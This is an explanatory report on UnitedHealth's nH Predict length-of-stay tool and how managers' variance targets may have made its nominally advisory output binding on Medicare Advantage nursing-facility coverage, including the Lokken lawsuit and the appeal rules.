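# Accountability when an insurer calls an algorithm advisory but managers enforce its outputs

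## How an advisory algorithm enters a coverage decision

US health insurers use predictive software when deciding which care to pay for. They usually describe it as advisory, meaning that it gives staff information but a nurse or doctor makes the decision. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest sellers of private Medicare plans, consistently told Senate investigators that their automated tools may only approve care and that a physician must make any final denial on medical grounds (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Refusal of Recovery*, 2024).

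Even when software is advisory, an employer can make staff rarely depart from its output, such as by measuring them against it or leaving them no time to form their own view. A person then signs a decision that the software has largely determined, and it is hard to say who is responsible for a wrong one. The main American dispute of this kind concerns nH Predict, a prediction tool from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that manages nursing-home and rehabilitation stays. Patients and their families have sued, and the court filings up to August 2026 contain no ruling on the merits.

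### What a nursing-home stay costs a plan

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for Americans aged 65 and older. People can get its benefits directly from the government, through traditional Medicare, or from a private Medicare Advantage plan, which must cover the same basic services. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, counted about 34.9 million people in Medicare Advantage in 2025, or 55 percent of those eligible, and estimated that the plans received $537 billion that year.

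Traditional Medicare pays hospitals and nursing facilities for the care they deliver, whereas a Medicare Advantage plan receives a monthly sum for each member and pays for the care itself. The sum depends partly on how the plan's bid to provide standard Medicare benefits compares with a benchmark. KFF's *How Medicare Pays Medicare Advantage Plans* defines the benchmark as the most the government will pay in a county for an average member. MedPAC's *Medicare Advantage program payment system* (2024) gives the rest of the formula. If the bid is below the benchmark, the bid becomes the base rate and the plan also receives a rebate of 50, 65 or 70 percent of the difference, depending on its quality rating. Otherwise, the benchmark becomes the base rate and members pay any excess as a premium. Medicare then multiplies the base rate by a risk score that reflects the member's age, sex, diagnoses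 and a few other characteristics. With a benchmark of $1,200 a month, a bid of $1,000 and a 65 percent rebate, the plan receives $1,000 plus a $130 rebate each month for a member of average risk.

That formula does not include the number of days a member spends in a nursing facility. When the facility charges the plan by the day, the plan pays for each additional day out of money it has already received.

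Post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, is expensive in a facility and often has a cheaper alternative at home. Skilled nursing facilities take patients who need daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in these facilities in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). It paid $24,000 for a stay in an inpatient rehabilitation facility and $43,000 for one in a long-term care hospital. MedPAC expected Medicare Advantage plans to receive an average of $16,242 per member for all of 2026, including rebates, according to HME News' *MedPAC report recommends increased pay for physicians, increased oversight of Medicare Advantage*. An average nursing-facility stay therefore costs roughly as much as a plan receives for an average member in a year, though plans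 negotiate their own prices and receive more for sicker members. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put the cost of 30 days of home health visits in 2022 at about $1,907.

An incentive to deny care does not show that any particular denial was wrong. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) points out that Congress created the program partly to contain costs. It adds that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, accepts insurers' reviews as a way to reduce inappropriate care. The Senate staff also acknowledged studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care and did as well as or better than other patients.

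### Two kinds of review

Insurers control this spending at two points. The first is prior authorization, in which the insurer reviews a service, such as a stay in a skilled nursing facility, before the patient receives it. In 2026, according to KFF, 95 percent of Medicare Advantage members belonged to plans that require prior authorization for these stays. The second is continued-stay review, which insurers and regulators also call concurrent review. During an approved stay, the insurer's staff periodically check whether to keep paying.

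Most of naviHealth's reviewing staff work on stays already under way. UnitedHealth Group counts about 2,000 care coordinators, the nurses and therapists who handle cases day to day. Of these, 460 work on prior authorization and 1,500 on continued stays. About 122 physician medical directors support them.

Both reviews are supposed to apply the same test of medical necessity. Medicare covers a stay if the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and if, as a practical matter, only a skilled nursing facility can provide it. The test depends on the individual patient's present condition. A predicted length of stay is estimated from the records of similar past patients. It may help in planning a discharge, but it does not show whether the patient meets the test.

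### One stay, from the hospital to the notice

*Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) describes Mrs. S, an 82-year-old Connecticut woman with multiple sclerosis who broke her leg falling from her wheelchair. Her doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks of daily therapy in a nursing facility before she could go home to her husband. Lipschutz, who writes for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, does not name Mrs. S's insurer or connect any software with her case. Her stay still illustrates the sequence of events, and UnitedHealth's lawyers, citing two company declarations, describe who does what at each point under naviHealth's procedures.

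Before admission, a care coordinator reviews the request for nursing-facility care and may approve it but not deny it. If the coordinator cannot establish that the stay is medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director, who can approve or deny it. Staff can consult a prediction even at this stage. A January 2022 presentation obtained by Senate investigators included a sample case in which the coordinator completes nH Predict while the patient is still in hospital, to determine the best placement. UnitedHealth Group says that medical directors never relied on the tool to deny care in prior authorization, and that coordinators stopped using it in those reviews in May 2023.

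Once the patient is in the facility, the coordinator schedules reviews. nH Predict estimates the patient's length of stay and gains in function, and shows where similar patients went afterwards. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use it to help set review dates but maintains that their clinical judgment governs the schedule. On the review date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director.

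The choice of review date affects coverage even if the physician never sees the prediction. A patient reviewed on day 7 can lose coverage that week, when a patient with the same injury whose review is on day 20 would still be covered.

Only a medical director can decide to stop paying. UnitedHealth says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. If so, the prediction influences which cases reach them and when, but their own judgment determines the result. The share of referred stays they approve indicates how much of a check they provide. A physician who approves half of the stays that coordinators refer is plainly exercising judgment. If the share is close to zero, either the coordinators refer only hopeless cases or the physician is signing denials without exercising independent judgment.

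The patient learns of the decision from a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. Under the federal regulation that FindLaw reproduces, this is notice of the insurer's decision, though the decision can look like the nursing facility's own because the facility delivers the notice. The facility must deliver it at least two days before coverage ends, and the patient must sign and date it. The notice lists the dates when coverage stops and when the patient may start owing money, and explains how to appeal. Mrs. S received her first notice seven days into her stay, when she still needed round-the-clock care and a mechanical lift to get out of bed.

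The notice does not explain the decision in detail. According to CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC*, the specific reasons come in a second document, the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage, which patients receive only if they appeal. It must state why the services are no longer necessary or covered, which Medicare rule applies, and how the rule fits the patient's situation. Medicare does not list software among the required contents, so a patient could read both documents without learning that a prediction had set the date of the review.

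### The appeal levels

Appeal deadlines are short. Under the steps on Medicare's consumer page *Fast appeals*, a patient who hears on Monday that coverage ends on Wednesday must appeal by noon on Tuesday. The appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside reviewer under contract to Medicare. The reviewer looks at the medical records, asks why the patient thinks coverage should continue, and decides by the close of business on the day after it has the information it needs.

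Appeals against a refused admission follow a different route, in which the insurer is the first reviewer. The table combines the Senate staff's account of that route with a chart of appeals when care is ending, from the Medicare Rights Center (2026), a nonprofit advice group.

| Level | Insurer refuses the admission | Insurer ends coverage of a stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The insurer reconsiders its own denial | Quality Improvement Organization; file by noon the day before coverage ends |
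| 2 | Independent Review Entity, which CMS hires; the case moves there automatically | The same organization with different staff; 60 days to file, ruling within 14 days |
| 3 | Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals | The same office, if enough money is at stake; 60 days to file, no deadline for a ruling |
| 4 | Medicare Appeals Council | The same council; 60 days to file, no deadline for a ruling |
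| 5 | Federal court | Federal district court; 60 days to file |

Once a case leaves the insurer, outside reviewers can restore or refuse coverage, and the insurer's prediction has no formal place in their review. Their rulings are therefore a useful check on the original decisions. The American College of Physician Advisors' *News to Note* (2026) reported that Acentra, the review organization for 29 states, sided with the patient in 48 percent of its Medicare Advantage nursing-facility cases. That figure covers only the cases that patients chose to contest.

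A patient who stays in the facility during an appeal and loses may owe the facility for every day after the coverage end date. A patient who also loses a second-level appeal owes for the days that review took. Until 2025, patients who left the facility lost the right to a fast appeal, and those who missed the noon deadline had to appeal to the insurer instead. LeadingAge's *New Year, New NOMNC and DENC Forms* explains that both groups have been able to appeal to the outside reviewer since January 2025. Medicare's consumer page, however, still directs late appeals to the insurer.

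Even after a patient wins an appeal, the insurer can issue a new notice. Mrs. S appealed six times in about six weeks and spent an estimated 20 hours a week on it. She developed serious pressure wounds, left after the last denial, and later had her leg amputated. Repeat notices appear to be common. In Acentra's figures, which Lipschutz cites, 27 percent of the Medicare Advantage notices were repeats within the same stay, often at weekly intervals. Scheduled reviews would produce that pattern whether or not an algorithm set the dates. Since the 2025 change, an insurer that has lost an appeal must state in its next Detailed Explanation what has changed in the patient's condition. Based on Acentra's data, Lipschutz doubts that insurers pay enough attention to this requirement.

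### Formal role, operational role and de facto automation

A tool's formal role is the one described in policies, contracts and public statements. UnitedHealth, for example, calls nH Predict a "care support tool". A tool's operational role is how much its output determines what staff decide. This depends on how managers run the department, so it can come to differ from the formal role without anyone rewriting a policy.

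In the extreme case, de facto automation, a person formally decides, but the outcome nearly always follows the output because departing from it is impractical or has adverse consequences. Agreement with a tool amounts to automation only if reviewers could not realistically have disagreed. If they agree with it 95 percent of the time, the tool may simply be accurate, or it may be predicting what they would have done anyway. Overrides, which are decisions that depart from the output, are therefore useful evidence about a system, as is what happens afterwards to the people who make them.

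Management can make an output binding in at least four ways, and they work differently.

An adherence target measures staff by how closely outcomes match the algorithm's output. Suppose a manager expects a coordinator's patients to leave, on average, within a few percent of their predicted length of stay. The coordinator cannot deny coverage, but every extra week she approves for one patient raises her average, and she has to offset it with shorter stays for others. Referring a case to the medical director does not hurt her average. The target therefore puts pressure on approvals, the one decision she can make alone.

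Managers may discipline staff who depart from the algorithm's output with a warning, a bad review or dismissal. They don't need to do this often, because a whole team can learn from one well-known firing. A milder method is to make staff ask a supervisor's permission for each override.

Time pressure needs no rule about the tool at all. Take a reviewer with 40 cases in an eight-hour day, where accepting the output takes two minutes and reading the record properly takes 30. She can read 14 records. In the other 26 cases she has to accept whatever the screen shows, however conscientious she is. (The figures are invented, but any heavy caseload gives a similar result.)

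A bonus that grows as spending falls penalizes only overrides that extend a patient's stay, so the prediction becomes a maximum. A target for matching the prediction would, at least on paper, also penalize stays that are too short. The incentive to save can apply to a whole company if an insurer pays its contractor more when members use less care.

Each method leaves its own records in performance reviews, personnel files, system logs and bonus plans, which patients never see. The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth have asked for employees' pay and disciplinary records, and UnitedHealth Group opposes the request as irrelevant and burdensome. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended wider federal rules, warning that nurses and doctors may face pressure to "rubber-stamp" a tool's recommendations even where the tool can only approve.

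### Why the label matters

Legal duties often depend on whether something counts as a decision and who made it. This matters in continued-stay review even when no software is involved. Medicare's notice and appeal rules apply to an "organization determination". According to CPR (2025), a coalition of rehabilitation groups, CMS found that some plans had excluded their reviews of patients already in care from that definition. Under that interpretation, a patient could lose coverage with no insurer decision that anyone could appeal. CMS's *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program* (2025) closed the gap by confirming that the definition includes decisions an insurer makes while the patient is receiving care.

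The same issue arises over whether a person or a tool makes the decision. UnitedHealth's Evidence of Coverage, which sets out what a plan promises its members, states that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions, and the surviving claims in the lawsuit depend on whether the company kept to that. A 2024 California law, quoted in King & Spalding's *Aetna's New 'Level of Severity Inpatient Payment Policy' and the Two-midnight Rule*, allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. An insurer can meet either standard on paper with a signature. It is much harder to settle whether a signature is enough when the signer had no practical way to disagree.

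Responsibility also spreads across several parties, whose plausible defenses can all be true of the same wrongful denial. The tool's maker can say it sold an estimate and told customers not to use it for denials. The insurer can say it hired a contractor with licensed staff. The manager can say they set a productivity goal and never handled a case, and the physician can say they applied Medicare's criteria to the file they received.

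Under the 2007 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, an insurer that delegates its coverage and appeal duties remains "ultimately responsible" for the contractor's compliance. Another provision of the Code requires each insurer to employ a licensed physician who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of all its medical-necessity decisions. An insurer must also keep paying until two days after the patient receives a valid notice. These provisions make the insurer answerable to regulators, whatever software its contractor runs. They do not cover the manager who set the target, and a patient who wants damages needs another legal ground, such as the contract.

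## naviHealth: a predicted length of stay becomes a staff target

naviHealth worked for other insurers long before UnitedHealth Group owned it. Tom Scully, who had run the federal Medicare agency under President George W. Bush, built the company around a small data firm called SeniorMetrix, which he bought for $6 million after seeing its algorithm. naviHealth offered to manage Medicare Advantage members' care for the first 60 to 90 days after a hospital stay, in return for a share of any savings. The company changed hands twice before UnitedHealth's Optum division bought it in May 2020 for $2.5 billion.

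Much of the public evidence about how naviHealth managed its staff comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news outlet. They obtained internal documents and interviewed current and former employees, most of them anonymously. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces the four articles they published in 2023. In February 2026, two naviHealth officials gave the company's account under penalty of perjury. The two accounts mostly describe different steps of the same process, so they contradict each other less than one might expect.

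### From a questionnaire to a number of days

In a 2019 white paper, *Can Value-Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM?*, naviHealth employees Leibensberger, Terrell and Gaetano write that nH Predict starts by measuring what a patient can do. The user answers 20 to 25 questions from a bank of 269 about mobility, daily activities and thinking. The software chooses each question based on the earlier answers, so a short questionnaire can still place the patient on a scale. A care coordinator STAT watched at work had to enter how much trouble a patient had eating with a spoon, whether he could understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to reach the toilet.

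The software also uses the main diagnosis, which it assigns to one of 17 impairment groups, and a severity ranking of the patient's other illnesses. STAT lists age and living situation among the inputs. nH Predict then searches for similar past patients. MedCity News (2018) reported that it drew on 4 million patient records, which naviHealth had been collecting since the mid-1990s. In 2023, STAT reported that the database covered 6 million patients.

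The software produces a six-page report that estimates the patient's length of stay, gains in function, daily hours of therapy, likely next destination and need for help after leaving. In STAT's example, it estimated a 17-day stay for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes.

In the white paper, Leibensberger and colleagues compared patients with a "Best Practice" dataset, which naviHealth built from the nursing facilities that performed best on efficiency and functional results. The predicted length of stay is therefore partly a standard, because it shows how long similar patients stayed in facilities that discharged people quickly and with good results. Patients in an ordinary facility would tend to exceed it even if nothing went wrong. The white paper calls the predicted stay and therapy hours "utilization targets".

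Its main evidence comes from one health plan in the Northeast between 2014 and early 2019. Average stays there fell from 18.7 days, 29 percent above target, to 14.1 days, 3 percent below it, which implies a target of about 14.5 days. Meanwhile, hospital readmissions fell, more patients went home, and patients' function at discharge stayed about the same. These results are good if the tool and naviHealth's staff produced them, but the company did the analysis itself and had no comparison group of patients it did not manage. Leibensberger and colleagues warned against treating 14.1 days as right for everyone, and wrote that the expected stay changes when obstacles to discharge appear.

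Critics told STAT that the estimate misses relevant information. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, said that nobody can know at admission what will happen later in a stay. An average also understates the needs of patients who are sicker than average. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at Berkeley who studies algorithmic bias, said that past stays reflect patients' family support, home layout and ability to pay. If earlier patients left because they ran out of money, the software treats their short stays as normal. naviHealth responded that its database includes members' location and "social vulnerability", but would not describe the contents further. It also could not point to a peer-reviewed study that checked predicted discharge dates against patients' outcomes.

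### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, went into a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. nH Predict estimated that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day her insurer stopped paying. Medical notes from that month show that her pain was at the top of the scale. She could not dress herself, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

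More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes.

Walter's insurer, Security Health Plan, hired naviHealth to manage nursing-home care. UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, so her case is not evidence of how UnitedHealth ran it. But it does show a physician using the prediction to help justify ending coverage. According to records that STAT obtained, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate two days before the denial, while also asserting that Walter had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria.

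Dolores Millam's case did involve UnitedHealthcare. She broke her leg in 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. The algorithm predicted a 15-day stay, and a couple of days after the predicted date, notice came that payment had ended. She stayed almost three months and was billed nearly $40,000. A judge later ordered full coverage, but an outside reviewer with no naviHealth targets to meet had earlier sided with the insurer, finding no medical need for daily skilled care. A denial close to the predicted date is therefore grounds for suspicion, but it does not prove that the physician followed the prediction.

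### The 3 percent and 1 percent targets

Several former employees told STAT that they found nH Predict useful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs. They objected to how managers used it after the Optum takeover, when the estimated discharge date became a date to hit. The white paper shows that the company had compared stays with targets before then. Documents from 2022 and 2023 that STAT obtained show managers holding individual coordinators to those targets.

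One document lists a coordinator's performance goals for 2023. The coordinator was to "ensure appropriate utilization" by keeping the variance between patients' stays and the algorithm's estimate to "<1% overall." The goal for 2022 had been less than 3 percent. A presentation to a larger group of employees also listed the 1 percent target and showed the coordinators' monthly results. They met the target early in 2023, but their variance rose above 1 percent in the summer.

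The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. STAT explained that if the algorithm allotted 100 days to ten patients, together they could use no more than 101. It is wrong to say that each stay had to end within 1 percent of its prediction.

naviHealth did not deny that the target existed. A spokesperson said that it used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. Supervisors would look into the reasons if someone missed it, but would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone. UnitedHealth called it false that naviHealth gave employees incentives to use a tool to deny care.

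The former coordinators described stricter enforcement, telling STAT that missing the target exposed them to discipline, including dismissal, whether or not Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one to give her name, said that supervisors held her personally to 3 percent and then to 1 percent. naviHealth put her on a performance plan and fired her in the spring of 2023. Lynch said the reasons included her length-of-stay figures and late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her case supports the claim that the target counted in discipline, but it doesn't show that missing the target was enough to get someone fired.

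Workload added to the pressure. The coordinator STAT watched had 27 patients, down from 40 not long before, and said it was impossible to process every case properly.

There was also a legitimate reason to want shorter stays. Patrick Conway, a former senior Medicare official who ran the Optum unit overseeing naviHealth, argued that most people would rather be at home. One former coordinator agreed, adding that the risk of infection is lower there. But neither patients' preference for home nor the lower infection risk explains why the margin had to be 1 percent.

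### What the margins allow

These targets leave coordinators little room. For example, if a coordinator has 20 patients whose predicted stays average 17 days, the predicted total is 340 days. A 3 percent margin allows 10.2 extra days across all 20 patients, and a 1 percent margin allows 3.4.

| What happens (illustrative) | Total days | Difference from prediction | Within 3%? | Within 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
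| Every patient leaves on the predicted day | 340 | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| One patient stays 3 days longer | 343 | +0.9% | Yes | Yes |
| One patient stays a week longer | 347 | +2.1% | Yes | No |
| Two patients stay a week longer | 354 | +4.1% | No | No |
| Two stay a week longer, and one returns to hospital on day 3 | 340 | 0% | Yes | Yes |

If naviHealth had applied the 1 percent limit to each patient, someone with a 17-day prediction could have stayed only about four hours longer than predicted. Under a combined limit, the coordinator can give one patient another week if the other 19 together use at least 3.6 fewer days than predicted. This supports the company's statement that the target did not dictate any individual's care. But if a patient's stay was cut to make room for someone else's, that patient's file would not show it.

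The last row of the table reflects the 2023 document's statement that the 1 percent included "short stays", in which patients soon return to hospital or choose to recover at home. A patient who was supposed to stay 17 days but returns to hospital on day 3 frees up 14 days, more than the whole 3 percent margin. A medical setback can therefore improve a coordinator's figures. The 2022 document did not mention short stays. If naviHealth left them out that year, the move from 3 percent to 1 percent may have tightened the target less than it appears, or not at all.

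The number of patients in the calculation matters too. Suppose that the predictions are right on average but that individual stays typically miss them by about eight days in either direction. The total for 20 patients would then typically be off by about 36 days, or roughly 10 percent, by chance alone. A coordinator who judged every case correctly would exceed the 1 percent limit almost half the time. Over a year, with some 430 patients, she would still exceed it about a third of the time. Across 100,000 patients chance would hardly matter, and a 1 percent overrun would be a real sign that stays were running longer than predicted. (The eight-day figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that one patient's delay does not affect another's.)

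naviHealth's spokesperson described the target as company-wide, and used that way it could be a reasonable check on spending. But the same percentage applied to one coordinator's monthly results would mostly measure luck, and the surest way to stay under it would be to hold every patient to the predicted date.

### Requests for longer stays

Employees complained about rejected extensions before the 1 percent target existed. In internal messages from 2021, staff in at least two states objected that naviHealth was cutting off patients they had clearly marked as not ready to leave. In two cases, the patients still needed days of intravenous antibiotics. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as a skilled service, so these were not close calls. But a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center cautioned that without the full details, nobody could say whether the denials broke the law.

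A supervisor answering complaints about one physician told staff that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior clinical manager at naviHealth told STAT that the company had not known of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read the whole file.

Former employees said managers questioned coordinators who repeatedly tried to extend stays and asked whether they needed retraining. Lynch and two other former coordinators told STAT naviHealth denied most of their requests for more time. One of Lynch's patients, a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery, could not climb the stairs in his home when his predicted date arrived. A manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. Lynch found the request humiliating, but she said Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer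 stay.

Staff also used the prediction in arguments with nursing homes. A training document from soon after the takeover suggested replies for coordinators to use when a nurse said a patient was unsafe to leave. They could answer that the projections came from similar patients around the country, and ask why this patient would be any different. naviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay, but the suggested replies still put the burden on the nursing home to show why its patient should be an exception to the estimate.

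The former staff said winning an appeal gave patients only a short reprieve. One said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many appeals. naviHealth replied that a second denial can follow when an obstacle to discharge is removed, for example when someone installs a ramp, or when the company disagrees with the outside reviewer.

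### Separate limits on who could be admitted

STAT's December 2023 article described written rules for prior authorization that did not depend on nH Predict. Front-line reviewers could not approve nursing-facility care for certain patients and had to send those requests to a physician. These patients included most permanent nursing-home residents, people whose dementia affected their ability to take part in therapy, people transferring from a long-term care hospital, and people with wounds, even those that exposed bone. naviHealth later made exceptions for some nursing-home residents, such as those with a new feeding tube.

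A current and a former employee said physicians usually denied these requests. naviHealth disputed this but said it did not know its denial rates. It said the cases were complex and needed a doctor's expertise. On November 8, 2023, managers told the reviewers they could use more discretion. The company attributed the change to a routine review of its procedures, not to the federal audits due to begin the following January.

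These rules matter here because they affected the reviewers' authority. Front-line staff can approve care but not deny it, so no nurse or therapist can refuse treatment alone. This protects patients less than it appears to, because managers can take away the power to approve without changing the ban on denials. Staff can then only refer the case to the one person who can deny care.

### What the company's officials swore to

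UnitedHealth Group filed two sworn declarations in the patients' lawsuit on February 4, 2026. In one, Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations since 2021, described the tool and the workflow. In the other, Andrea Vogler, who oversees the training of medical directors, described the physicians' reviews.

Druga confirmed under oath UnitedHealth's account that coordinators approve or refer cases and have the final say on the review dates that nH Predict helps to set. On the main dispute, she stated that naviHealth does not use the tool or its reports to deny care, and that only medical directors can deny it, by applying Medicare's criteria. Vogler swore that the physicians review each nursing-facility patient's clinical information individually, and that new physicians train for eight to twelve weeks.

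UnitedHealth's lawyers went further in the accompanying brief, writing that medical directors decide "without relying on nH Predict" and never relied on it to deny prior authorization. They cited Druga for both points, but her declaration contains neither statement. Vogler does not mention nH Predict. Druga's denial is in the present tense, while STAT's evidence covers 2019 to 2023. UnitedHealth's witnesses have therefore not sworn to all of the company's position, though it may be true for the whole period.

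She was more specific about prior authorization. She said that from 2019 until naviHealth ended the practice in May 2023, reviewers ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request to a medical director, but she did not say whether the physician read it. Under that procedure, staff produced a prediction for exactly the requests that a physician might deny. Two employees told STAT that naviHealth used the algorithm to screen requests, which would mean that it influenced the decision to refer. The January 2022 presentation that Senate investigators obtained fits the employees' account better, because the coordinator in its sample case runs the tool to choose where the patient should go.

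Neither declaration mentions the 1 percent target, or any other measure of coordinators' performance.

### How both accounts could be true

Consider a hypothetical patient with a predicted stay of 17 days.

1. On the second day, the coordinator completes the questionnaire, gets the estimate and tells the family the tentative discharge date. STAT found instructions to do this on the first visit, so that a later denial would not come as a surprise.
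2. The coordinator schedules a review for day 14. naviHealth's *Clinical Documentation Submission Requirements* (2022), a guide for nursing facilities, has coordinators set a "Next Review Date" for weekly updates. Day 14 also leaves time to give the required two days' notice before day 17.
3. On day 14, the patient can walk with help but cannot manage stairs. The coordinator could approve another week. Her caseload is already three days over its prediction, however, and the extra week would put her well past the target. She decides that she cannot be sure the stay is still necessary and refers the case.
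4. A medical director reads the file, concludes that the patient could get therapy at home, and denies further coverage. The physician never looks at the nH Predict report.
5. The facility delivers the notice on day 15, and coverage ends on day 17.

Everything Druga and Vogler swore to is true in this case. The coordinator did not deny coverage and set the review date herself, and a physician applied Medicare's criteria to an individual patient. The former employees' description is also accurate, because coverage ended on the predicted day and the target discouraged the coordinator from preventing it. The prediction influenced when the stay was questioned and whether a physician reviewed it. The same patient might have had another week of coverage if the review had been later or the coordinator had no target to meet.

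This mechanism matters most for patients about whom careful clinicians could disagree. If a patient plainly needs daily skilled care, a physician who reads the file should approve the stay however the case reached them, and the referral only adds some time. The former coordinators' claim that naviHealth denied most of their requests suggests that physicians did not correct for the pressure on referrals, but the claim rests on three people's memories.

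Some of the evidence does not fit this reconciliation. STAT reported that physicians deferred to the algorithm even when coordinators argued for more time, and in Walter's case a physician cited the estimate directly. The accounts also differ on what coordinators could do. Druga swore that coordinators may approve a continued stay themselves, but the former coordinators described asking for extensions and being refused. They may have needed a manager's permission in practice, or they may have been referring cases to physicians with a recommendation to approve. If they needed permission, they had much less authority in practice than the declaration implies.

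The lawsuit has so far added little independent evidence on these points. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that naviHealth disciplines and fires staff who depart from the prediction, but it cites STAT for this. UnitedHealth resisted handing over coordinators' performance measures, arguing that coordinators do not issue denials, so the measures could not show how medical directors decide. If the prediction influences decisions through coordinators' referrals, however, those are the records that would show it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to produce performance and disciplinary records for coordinators and medical directors back to November 2017, but did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The personnel files may still show little about why people lost their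 jobs. A UnitedHealth human resources director swore that the files generally leave out managers' notes and may record a dismissal only with a code such as "involuntary".

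## Lokken v. UnitedHealth: holding the insurer to its written promise

The patients' lawsuit is named for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in spring 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's records show the fractures and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it denies the plaintiffs' account of how it used nH Predict.

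The plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth Group, UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth in November 2023 and want to represent a nationwide class of patients. Their amended complaint made seven claims under state law, and Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of them in February 2025. The remaining two concern a promise in the Evidence of Coverage about who would make decisions.

### Why only the contract claims survived

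UnitedHealth gave two main reasons for dismissing the whole case, and Judge Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on both in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so he made no finding about what nH Predict does. At a hearing the previous August, UnitedHealth's lawyer "strongly" denied that artificial intelligence replaced clinicians' individual decisions, but acknowledged that the judge would not settle the point that day (*Motions Hearing*, 2024).

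UnitedHealth argued, among other things, that the patients had sued too early. People with a claim under Medicare must normally finish the government's appeals process before going to court, and none of the plaintiffs had. They were challenging how UnitedHealth reached its decisions, but Judge Tunheim held that the requirement still applied because their complaint was essentially about a denial of benefits.

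The judge waived the requirement that patients get a final decision on their appeals before suing. Patients who lose coverage during a stay must pay for care themselves or go without, and some allegedly got worse or died, which a later payment cannot put right. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the appeals process. If so, hardly any patient could get a final decision.

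Preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting or overlapping state law, hurt the case much more. Until 2003, the Medicare Act displaced state rules for private plans only if they were inconsistent with federal standards. Congress then removed that condition, exempting only state licensing and solvency laws. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, whose decisions bind Minnesota's federal judges, held in *Wehbi* (2021) that the amended Act displaces a state law if it regulates the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrates the purpose of one. Judge Tunheim concluded that this test applies to claims based on judge-made law as well as to statutes.

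He therefore considered what each claim would require a court to decide. The unjust enrichment claim failed because a court would have to work out which medical bills UnitedHealth should have paid, and Medicare's rules define what plans cover. The bad-faith claim failed because a court would have to judge whether the denials and the use of nH Predict to make them were reasonable, and Medicare regulates how plans make coverage decisions. Three claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes that essentially require insurers to evaluate claims by reasonable standards also failed.

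The contract claims depend on UnitedHealthcare's Evidence of Coverage, which states that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you receive". A court can compare that sentence with what happened without deciding whether a patient needed more care or whether the software worked well. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) concluded that the ruling made similar suits possible, if they challenge only whether an insurer's use of AI matches its contract.

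In *Letter from Defendants* (Pappas, 2025), UnitedHealth sought permission to file a motion for reconsideration or clarification. Judge Tunheim refused to reconsider but clarified that the contract claims cover only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage.

The distinction he drew may not survive an appeal. The question of who made a coverage decision is close to the question of how plans make those decisions, and UnitedHealth still lists preemption among its defenses. In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that plaintiffs could not use state law to challenge UnitedHealthcare's marketing of its Medicare Advantage plans, as Hilton (2026) reported in *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*. That ruling does not bind courts in Minnesota, and a contractual promise is a firmer basis for a claim than an advertisement, but both kinds of case are about what the company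 told its members.

### What counts as making a decision

The sentence in the Evidence of Coverage does not bar staff from using software or working to targets. "Clinical Services Staff" could well include naviHealth's care coordinators, who are nurses and therapists. UnitedHealth can therefore argue that it kept its promise whenever a coordinator referred a case and a medical director signed the denial.

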